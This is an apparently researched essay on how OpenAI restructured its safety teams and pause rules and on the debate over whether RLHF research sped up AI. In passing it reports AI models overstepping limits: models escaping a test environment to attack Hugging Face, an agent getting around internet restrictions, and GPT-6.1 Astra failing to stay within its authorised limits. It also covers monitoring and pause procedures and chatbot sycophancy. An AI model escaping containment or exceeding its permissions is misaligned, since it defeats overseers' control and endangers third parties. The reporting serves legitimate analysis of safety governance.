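OpenAI still had several groups with safety duties after it closed Superalignment in May 2024. Over the next two years it closed two of them and kept changing the leadership of a third. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under a vice president of research.

| Group | Main job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Advise executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | OpenAI closed it in October 2024 |
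| Mission Alignment | Explain OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | OpenAI closed it in February 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Build safety training, monitoring and safeguards for released models | It moved under a vice president of research in July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Test for and forecast catastrophic risks | The *Financial Times* reported its closure in August 2026, which OpenAI denies |

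### An adviser leaves

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company. He mostly did policy research and advising, and didn't train models. When he left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

According to Brundage's farewell message, which Obsolete reproduces, his team's economic researchers moved to OpenAI's new chief economist and the others joined various teams. Brundage also arranged to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI was then setting up.

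Brundage wanted to publish more freely. He had helped write OpenAI's rules on what staff could publish and thought some limits were reasonable, but the constraints had "become too much" for him. He also said he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. A commentator quoted in Obsolete concluded that the executives and board weren't listening, but Brundage didn't say so. He told colleagues that raising concerns usually has milder consequences than people expect. OpenAI had offered to support his independent work.

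When OpenAI closed Brundage's team, its leaders lost advisers who had no product to deliver. The closure is weaker evidence that demand for preference training was absorbing safety researchers, because the team had never supplied that training.

### Preparedness changes hands

The Preparedness team depended on the people OpenAI paid to improve its models. Evan Mays, one of its engineers, described the team's work at an event for expert trainers that OpenAI (2024) posted online. The team rated the risk from models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also tried to forecast when models would acquire dangerous abilities, so that OpenAI could plan its safeguards.

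In one experiment, the team gave biology students and researchers a problem related to catastrophic risk. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use ChatGPT. The difference between their results indicated how much the model helped. Mays said many of the trainers at the event had worked on this experiment. Outside experts also built hacking challenges in which a model had to break into another computer and retrieve hidden information. Mays said his team needed hundreds or thousands of these challenges and could not have produced them without the outside experts.

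In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety job with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in early 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team.

By April 2025, OpenAI was already saying that Preparedness work was spread across several teams. A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group now decided which safeguards a model needed. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, was its first chair under a system of one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the group. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, chaired that committee, which Altman had left in September 2024.

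The people who tested models therefore did not necessarily decide how OpenAI should respond to the results. A committee can give safety staff more influence than an organisation chart shows. But outsiders could not easily judge how independent this committee was, because OpenAI did not publish the members' names.

Preparedness also had less time to work. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told *Obsolete* that such descriptions were not "very fair" and that the company's practices were still rigorous. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

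### Why Mission Alignment is a poor test

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team the same month. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Ropek (2026) described it as a team that worked to keep AI systems safe and consistent with human values. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described the team more narrowly, as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the effects of AI.

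The second description fits the available evidence better. Platformer, which broke the news, reported that the Mission Alignment team had seven employees and existed to promote OpenAI's mission. OpenAI moved them to other teams and said they would do similar work there. Superalignment was a different kind of team, with about 25 people, a technical research programme and a promise of compute, although some later articles treated Mission Alignment as its successor. Mission Alignment's closure is therefore weak evidence about alignment research, but it was not trivial, because the team may also have checked whether OpenAI's own conduct matched its mission.

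Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist and studied how AI might change the world. He resigned five months later, the same week staff learned of the merger.

### The July 2026 merger

In July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, then a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Zeff, who saw the memo and reported it for Wired, wrote that Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, had told staff that week that he was leaving.

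Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and taken over Safety Systems from Lilian Weng in 2024. His organisation trained models to follow safety policies, monitored them in use and developed ways to limit harm. Saachi Jain, who had led some of its teams, became interim head.

| Responsibility | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke (his manager does not appear in press reports) | Saachi Jain, who reports to Glaese |
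| Alignment research | Mia Glaese | Mia Glaese |
| Safety and alignment together | No shared head below the top executives in press reports | Mia Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen |

*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, says that Glaese reports to Chen, which fits Chen's role in announcing the change. Whom Heidecke reported to before the merger is more important but less clear. If he reported to Altman, the merger put two executives between the head of safety and the chief executive. If he already reported to Chen, the merger added only one layer, and safety was already part of the research organisation before July. *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, in The Next Web, says this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety staff under a research leader, so the change may have been smaller than the headlines suggested.

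Chen said OpenAI merged the teams because it was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. OpenAI had moved the Model Behavior team into post-training for the same reason. Early involvement matters more when releases come faster, because a late check leaves less time to fix problems.

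The published parts of Chen's memo do not suggest releasing models more slowly, though shorter release cycles are also a good reason to do so. Chen was responsible for the pace of research as well as for safety, and in 2025 OpenAI had told him to integrate research closely with product development. He could fix the coordination problem without giving anyone the power to tell him the schedule was too fast.

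OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the week of the reorganisation. The company called the model its best for coding tasks that an AI does largely by itself, but acknowledged that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Safety staff had evidently found these problems and got them published. They may have considered the remaining risk acceptable, or managers may have overruled them and released the model anyway.

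### What Heidecke's departure can show

Heidecke has not publicly explained why he left. He may have objected to losing his place in the organisation, or he may have decided to leave before the merger, in which case his departure would have given Chen a convenient time to combine the teams. Gizmodo remarked on the high turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, but found no direct evidence that OpenAI had removed Heidecke to speed up its launches.

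Many other senior people left that summer. Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, the company's head of ethics, had worked on safety or related questions, but OpenAI also lost its revenue chief, its former chief operating officer and Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* quotes an unnamed source who saw the departures as an overdue removal of weak managers before OpenAI went public.

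This makes it less likely that OpenAI singled out safety staff. The turnover may still have hurt safety teams more than others, because an experienced safety leader's influence depends partly on knowing what the company has promised and whom to ask for help. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that even insiders struggled to find out which safety promises OpenAI had made and who was carrying them out.

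### From Sparrow to vice president

Glaese was one of the two technical leads on Sparrow, the preference-trained chatbot that DeepMind never released. By 2024 she was head of human data at OpenAI, where her team supplied human judgements and expert-written tasks for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the video generator Sora. The team also supported Preparedness and Safety Systems. By July 2026 she had become head of alignment, and the merger also gave her authority over the safety teams.

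Her career fits the influence reading better than almost any other in this history. Through preference training, she moved from a research project on safer dialogue to a job that every major model depended on, and later to one of OpenAI's most senior safety positions. As head of human data, she would have known what product teams needed and what safety teams were asking for. Someone who has managed the supply of human data may be better at getting safety work into a model than a researcher who has worked only on theory.

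But her work was never only about safety. OpenAI introduced her in 2024 as a researcher who advanced AI capabilities in ways that agreed with human values, and at DeepMind she had also worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. OpenAI may have promoted her for her management skills, broad technical experience or willingness to work closely with product teams. Her promotion therefore also fits a version of the absorption reading, in which safety researchers gain authority if their work helps to ship models.

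The departures complicate the story further. Leike and Schulman knew at least as much about preference training, and both had left by August 2024. Heidecke's work included reward systems based on written rules, a technique close to Sparrow's, and he left just as Glaese took charge of his teams. Weng reached the top safety job through robotics and applied research instead.

Glaese is an example chosen because she reached a senior position, so her career cannot show how often preference training leads to one. A fair test would take everyone who worked on preference training at the large labs in, say, 2022 and compare their later careers with those of similar researchers in other fields.

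### The dispute over Preparedness

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected the site's earlier article and said the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team.

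The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not dispute that the team's work was divided by subject. The two sides mainly disagree about whether several specialists with the same boss are still a team. OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in April 2025, so the work may have changed less in 2026 than the news suggested.

Losing a dedicated head could still matter. A model might be slightly below the danger level in both biology and hacking but dangerous to release because of the combination. Scandinaro could have made that argument as his main job, but Jain has to make it while also running the rest of safety. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI in a narrower role, studying the consequences of AI systems that improve themselves.

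The Next Web raised the concern that people on the teams shipping products would now make decisions about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's reply partly addresses this, since those specialists report to the head of safety. But the head of safety reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

### Integration or independence

Integration can involve safety staff earlier and keep them working on real problems. Weng said in 2024 that seeing how people used released models kept her team's choice of problems and methods grounded. A company with a separate risk team can also send warnings there and forget them, as The Next Web noted.

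Critics of the merger think a safety team needs distance from research so that it can delay or block a product. An executive responsible for both will settle many disagreements in private, perhaps before anyone outside the group knows about them. The executive may settle them well, but if they decide that a questionable model is safe enough, the head of safety has to go above that executive to object.

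These arguments are about different tasks. Designing safer training benefits from close cooperation, but judging whether the training worked requires someone who is free to say it didn't. OpenAI could integrate the design work and keep the evaluation independent. The board's Safety and Security Committee offers one way to do this because its chair is not an OpenAI manager, and Christiano joined it in September 2026. However, the committee relies on staff for information, and the merger put most of the relevant staff under one executive.

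### The August pauses

Soon after the merger, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. Later that month, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not count as "Critical" under OpenAI's safety rules, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as "High", one level lower.

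On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing the release of Astra, its next major model, because of what it had found about the model's hacking abilities. Astra had not taken part in the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over concerns about hacking. Eleven days later OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. Gonzales (2026) reported in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

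The Astra decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests could affect a launch even after the reorganisation. The company measured a danger, compared it with a threshold and changed its plans at some commercial cost. But the decision came after the Hugging Face attack, when another incident would have been especially damaging. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company attributed its new safety practices to both the attack and the findings about Astra. OpenAI has also not said who decided to slow the model. Glaese's team may have insisted on it, or Altman may already have been willing.

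OpenAI also introduced a more specific power to stop work. Its monitoring system now looks for signs that a model is trying to steal data, cause damage or get around its safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, safety, security and research staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so a suspicious training run could continue for about an hour after detection.

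This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is unusual among the cases described so far. Superalignment's researchers had to persuade managers to give them processors, and Anthropic's safety staff now have to persuade managers to pause. Under this rule, uncertainty is supposed to be enough to stop a run. But research staff share the decision, and the rule covers training and testing but not launches.

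AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after slowing the release. The company had announced that it would add extra safeguards and at first limit the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. Meanwhile, it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which defines its danger levels. OpenAI may have needed better rules for more capable models, but its thresholds do not firmly bind it if it can rewrite them as its models reach them.

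### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI said it would stop much more of its work, pausing other training, testing and use of its most capable models whenever these involved tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent in training that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

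The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of a power to stop a release. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped plans for a public release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI found the fault before customers could use the model and gave up a launch that was weeks away.

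Even so, the decision does not show that the merger worked, because an independent safety department might have stopped the same model. OpenAI also made the decision days after the September pause, when releasing a model that ignored its limits would have been hard to defend. Customers also had reason to avoid such a model, since many would have given it access to their code and records. Safety staff would need more power to stop a profitable model whose danger buyers could not see, and OpenAI has not publicly described a case in which they stopped one.

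## Would product teams have built preference training anyway?

By 2022 OpenAI needed its language models to follow instructions, and its alignment researchers had a method ready. Providing it gained them a place in the development of the company's main models. How much they gave OpenAI in return depends on how long it would otherwise have waited for preference training or something equally good. If a product team would have built it six months later, the researchers saved the company six months. If nobody else would have built it for many years, they gave OpenAI a commercial breakthrough, and anyone judging whether the trade was worthwhile has to weigh the influence they gained against the faster and richer industry that followed.

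If product researchers could soon have done the same work, alignment researchers did less to speed up AI, but they also had less bargaining power and could expect less influence.

### Christiano's defence

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, Paul Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He started from his view, held since 2015, that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have serious problems, because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an action, and because a model might behave well until it could do something harmful too quickly for anyone to stop it.

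He worked on a method with such problems because most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human evaluations would cost too much. They dismissed the method for that reason and took no interest in its deeper difficulties. The remedies he had in mind, such as debate between AI systems, also rely on expensive feedback, and nobody could build them until the basic method worked. He considered replacing human judges with an algorithm, only to show that a practical amount of feedback was enough. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

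Christiano also explains what happened to the team, which is unclear from the papers' footnotes. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and started a larger group the next year to train language models on human feedback. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind. Once the summarisation results looked ready for production, some members began applying them to OpenAI's models. Ryan Lowe ended up leading that work, which became a separate team. Christiano left in early 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over his team. Commercial use of preference training had therefore begun to divide the alignment staff well before ChatGPT, although the longer-term team survived.

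Critics of RLHF research mainly objected that it made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more as the industry grew, but argued that the more money it could make, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it without help from safety researchers.

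He also thought safety researchers were too few, and too little focused on speeding up AI, to account for much of its progress. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He put the effect at a few tenths of a percent of progress over those years. Taking 0.3% of four years gives

$$0.003\times4\times365\approx4\ \text{days}$$

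This matches his guess that he sped up the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days. He called these numbers wild guesses, and he was estimating the consequences of his own career.

He thought even a successful delay might not have helped much, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change when they found out what it could do. He expected most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so he valued extra time in 2020 less than extra time later.

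Another objection was that RLHF hides a model's faults and gives its developers a false sense of security. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF. He added that they can also use it to produce the failures they most want to study, by training a model to please a weak judge and then having a stronger judge check the results.

Christiano did not defend all work on RLHF. He told readers to reject "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and said that researchers should be able to explain which important failure their work addresses. By that standard, using a reward model to make a chatbot's tone more pleasant does not in itself count as alignment research. He wanted more work on questions that human judges can't easily answer, on rare failures with very high stakes, and on cases where a model appears to have information that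 it leaves out of its answers to users. A lab could therefore double its preference-training staff without adding anyone to the problems that worried him.

### Habryka's $10 billion objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, gave the strongest reply in the comments. He was baffled that anyone could call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

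Habryka didn't think other companies had been about to build preference training. He said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (the gap was actually longer, since GPT-3 came out in 2020), and that no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in that time. Anthropic had one, but he did not count it because many of its people had come from OpenAI. He said he would find the opposing argument more persuasive if an organisation outside Christiano's influence had developed the method.

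DeepMind's Sparrow does not pass that test, because Irving helped supervise it after starting the equivalent team at OpenAI. Llama 2 comes closer, since Meta trained it on human comparisons without a long-term alignment team. But Meta released it in July 2023, after the method had been public for years and ChatGPT had proved its value. Llama 2 is therefore good evidence that product researchers could copy preference training, but much weaker evidence that they would have invented it.

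Christiano's best example of someone who would have built preference training anyway was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman would have moved to language models after GPT-3 even without RLHF, and "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety. He thought Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

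Schulman's prior knowledge of InstructGPT matters more than his motives. He co-wrote the paper, so ChatGPT is not evidence of what his group would have done without the alignment team's work. But most of ChatGPT's likely core group had not worked on InstructGPT, so OpenAI had plenty of other people who could have developed a similar method once they wanted a chatbot.

### How much did RLHF add to ChatGPT?

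Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. It was easy to use, it was offered directly to the public instead of to software developers, and most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out by the time GPT-4 appeared, and that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

He cited two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning with a reward model only on text-davinci-003, and he thought this made a real but modest difference. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because OpenAI had also used it to train text-davinci-002, which learned to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highly. The two models may also have had different training data.

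Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to offer a better test in February 2023. An alter ego called Sydney emerged and threatened users, which Delaney and colleagues cite as an example of a company damaging its reputation. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed that the next best method produced a chatbot no company could sell.

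The Sydney example supports Habryka's view that RLHF does more to prevent terrible answers than to improve typical ones. A company putting its name on a chatbot has to worry about terrible answers. But Sydney is only one product, and nobody in the exchange knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it. Microsoft may have used poor data, since other chatbots trained without RLHF did not repeat themselves as badly. Sydney also searched the web, which gave mischievous users another way to manipulate it.

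Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion once they explained what they were counting. Habryka meant investment across the whole industry, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Ten billion dollars would be 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he was probably happy to accept an increase of that size. They still disagreed about how the increase affected when artificial general intelligence would arrive.

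| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks, or a little less |
| Main reason for the estimate | A small rise in total investment | The extra money goes more directly towards AGI, and might start a serious race |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small, since imitation would have done nearly as well | At least half |

Habryka's estimates imply that RLHF itself brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. That is far more than the few days Christiano had attributed to his own work, but neither figure is based on measurement. Habryka also worried because he thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the existing AGI labs, and that governments would find it harder to regulate AI once two companies that large were committed to it.

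### A head start and its value

Critics also argued that alignment researchers had either achieved nothing by developing RLHF first, because companies would have developed it anyway, or accelerated AI, because companies would not have. Christiano replied that most scientific work matters because it makes something happen sooner or in a different form. He had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could start on the next problem, and he preferred that companies adopt a clean, flexible method rather than a collection of improvised fixes.

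This defence succeeds only if the researchers used the head start well. Christiano had expected methods in which AI systems debate or divide up hard questions to give interesting results on medium-sized versions of GPT-3, but he conceded that they needed models about 100 times larger. He therefore thought the most compelling argument against his work's value was that alignment researchers could have waited for companies to build RLHF and spent the intervening years on something that worked with smaller models.

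Christiano thought safety-minded people had probably done more harm by helping to train large language models than by developing RLHF. By that standard, the most important staffing decision was putting Anthropic's future founders in charge of GPT-3.

The evidence suggests that product teams would still have built preference training, but later. Other researchers were already training models to follow instructions with public data. OpenAI's contractors liked these models much less than InstructGPT, so a company relying on such models would have had a reason to collect its own human judgements. No one knows how long that would have taken, but a year's delay in 2022 could have changed which company launched the first popular chatbot.

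### Leaving it to the product teams

Even if alignment researchers were right to start preference training, they may have been wrong to continue it. One argument is that companies will train their models to do what the companies want anyway, and they need human feedback to do so. People who fear advanced AI mostly fear that this training won't be enough. On this view, safety researchers should leave RLHF to product teams and study the problems it doesn't solve, such as a model learning to win approval instead of doing what people want.

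The argument that product teams would have built preference training anyway was much weaker in 2017 than in 2023. Product teams had no commercial language models to train in 2017, and most of the researchers Christiano spoke to thought the method was impractical. Once OpenAI had a large post-training organisation, an alignment researcher who improved ordinary RLHF was probably doing work that someone else would have done.

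One reply is that safety researchers can pursue goals that customers do not ask for. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, tried to make a reward model's error rate extremely low. A product team would have little reason to do this if occasional mistakes did not hurt sales. Training real models also gives researchers experience they may need later for very powerful ones. Christiano added that it is hard to interest people in a problem RLHF cannot solve until someone has tried RLHF.

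Safety researchers' early involvement may also have influenced which methods companies chose. A decade before this debate, alignment researchers worried about how anyone could write human values into a formula. By the time of the debate, they could assume that companies would use human feedback. People who think this method is safer than the alternatives can count its rapid adoption as a success for safety, even if product teams now do nearly all the work.

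Under this division, researchers who leave preference training may start useful work on current models late, as Google DeepMind's alignment team probably did. A lab could reduce this risk by lending researchers to a product team for a particular project, but it would have to let them return afterward.

### What the labs published

If the division of labour were working, alignment researchers would publish less on methods that products already used and more on problems with no commercial demand. Delaney and colleagues provide a partial check. They searched the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used a program to find papers with relevant words in the title whose first author worked at one of the three. They kept only research on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each paper in the one category that fitted best. The table shows the 80 papers by category.

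| Category | Papers | Share | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Train models on better human judgements, including of work that people struggle to assess |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Explain a model's internal workings |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Prevent failures in unusual situations or under attack |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Test for dangerous abilities |
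| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Make models report what they believe |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Build systems that are safe by construction |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Remove dangerous knowledge |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Create small examples of deception and other faults to study |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting |
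| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Limit the damage a misaligned model can do |

The human feedback category includes both RLHF and methods that were not ready for products, such as debate. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods closest to use, because those bring benefits sooner and more reliably. Without separate totals for RLHF and debate, the 39% could reflect either a healthy division of labour or none at all.

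The rest of the table only partly fits commercial incentives. Restraining a model's pursuit of power could make the model worse at long tasks such as managing a supply chain, so companies had a reason to neglect that category. Interpretability was the second largest category, although most customers would never notice progress in it. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than business incentives do.

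They did not expect companies' incentives to grow much in three neglected categories: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought progress there might be slow without outside money or researchers. Research on controlling untrusted AIs was also missing, but they left it off this list because they expected interest in it to grow. Google DeepMind's later monitoring of its internal AI agents suggests they were right.

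These counts are weak evidence about staffing. A paper by two people counts as much as one by 50, and the classification does not separate papers by alignment teams from papers by product teams. The period also begins in January 2022, when OpenAI made the InstructGPT models its default. That is too late to show whether product researchers would have invented the method themselves.

### Do alignment scores just measure ability?

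Product teams might also have made models more "aligned" without trying, by making them more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. They use the term to mean presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and combined the results into one capability score per model:

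$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12}w_j z_{ij}$$

*z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s score on test *j*, adjusted so that every test has the same average and spread. The weights *w*ⱼ come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination that best separates the models. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

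$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

*d*ᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks, and *n* is the number of models. If both lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

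| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged by a language model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7% | 77.2% |
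| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the two tests of alignment with human preferences, rose with capability, as one would expect if people prefer answers from smarter models. A product team that trained a larger model could therefore report better "alignment" without employing an alignment researcher. But flattery got worse, with more capable chat models repeating users' opinions more often. That makes flattery a good candidate for safety researchers looking for a problem that larger models will not solve for them.

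The correlations do not show that preference training is unimportant. All 26 models already had some training to follow instructions, so comparing them misses most of what that training added. OpenAI's contractors preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, so capability alone probably doesn't decide people's choices. But Ren and colleagues found that some of the best models without chat training beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so a company could improve its chatbot a lot by improving the underlying model.

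Their criticism of scalable oversight is less convincing. They found that GPQA mostly measures capability and concluded that developers could easily use such tests for safetywashing. But oversight researchers use these hard questions to test whether a weak judge can get correct answers out of a stronger system, and a model's own score doesn't measure that.

Later work has made the scores look less reliable as a guide to either kind of progress. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with the reasoning tests than with the other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark reported for recent commercial releases, so a company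 could present better reasoning as a reduction in bias.

Benchmark results cannot show who produced an improvement, because a score may rise when an alignment team finds a better method, a product team buys more human data, or the company trains a larger model. But they can suggest where specialised safety work still makes a difference. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than growth in capability alone would predict. A product team could also do that training if customers demanded it, so the finding supports funding the work more strongly than it supports giving it to a separate safety team.
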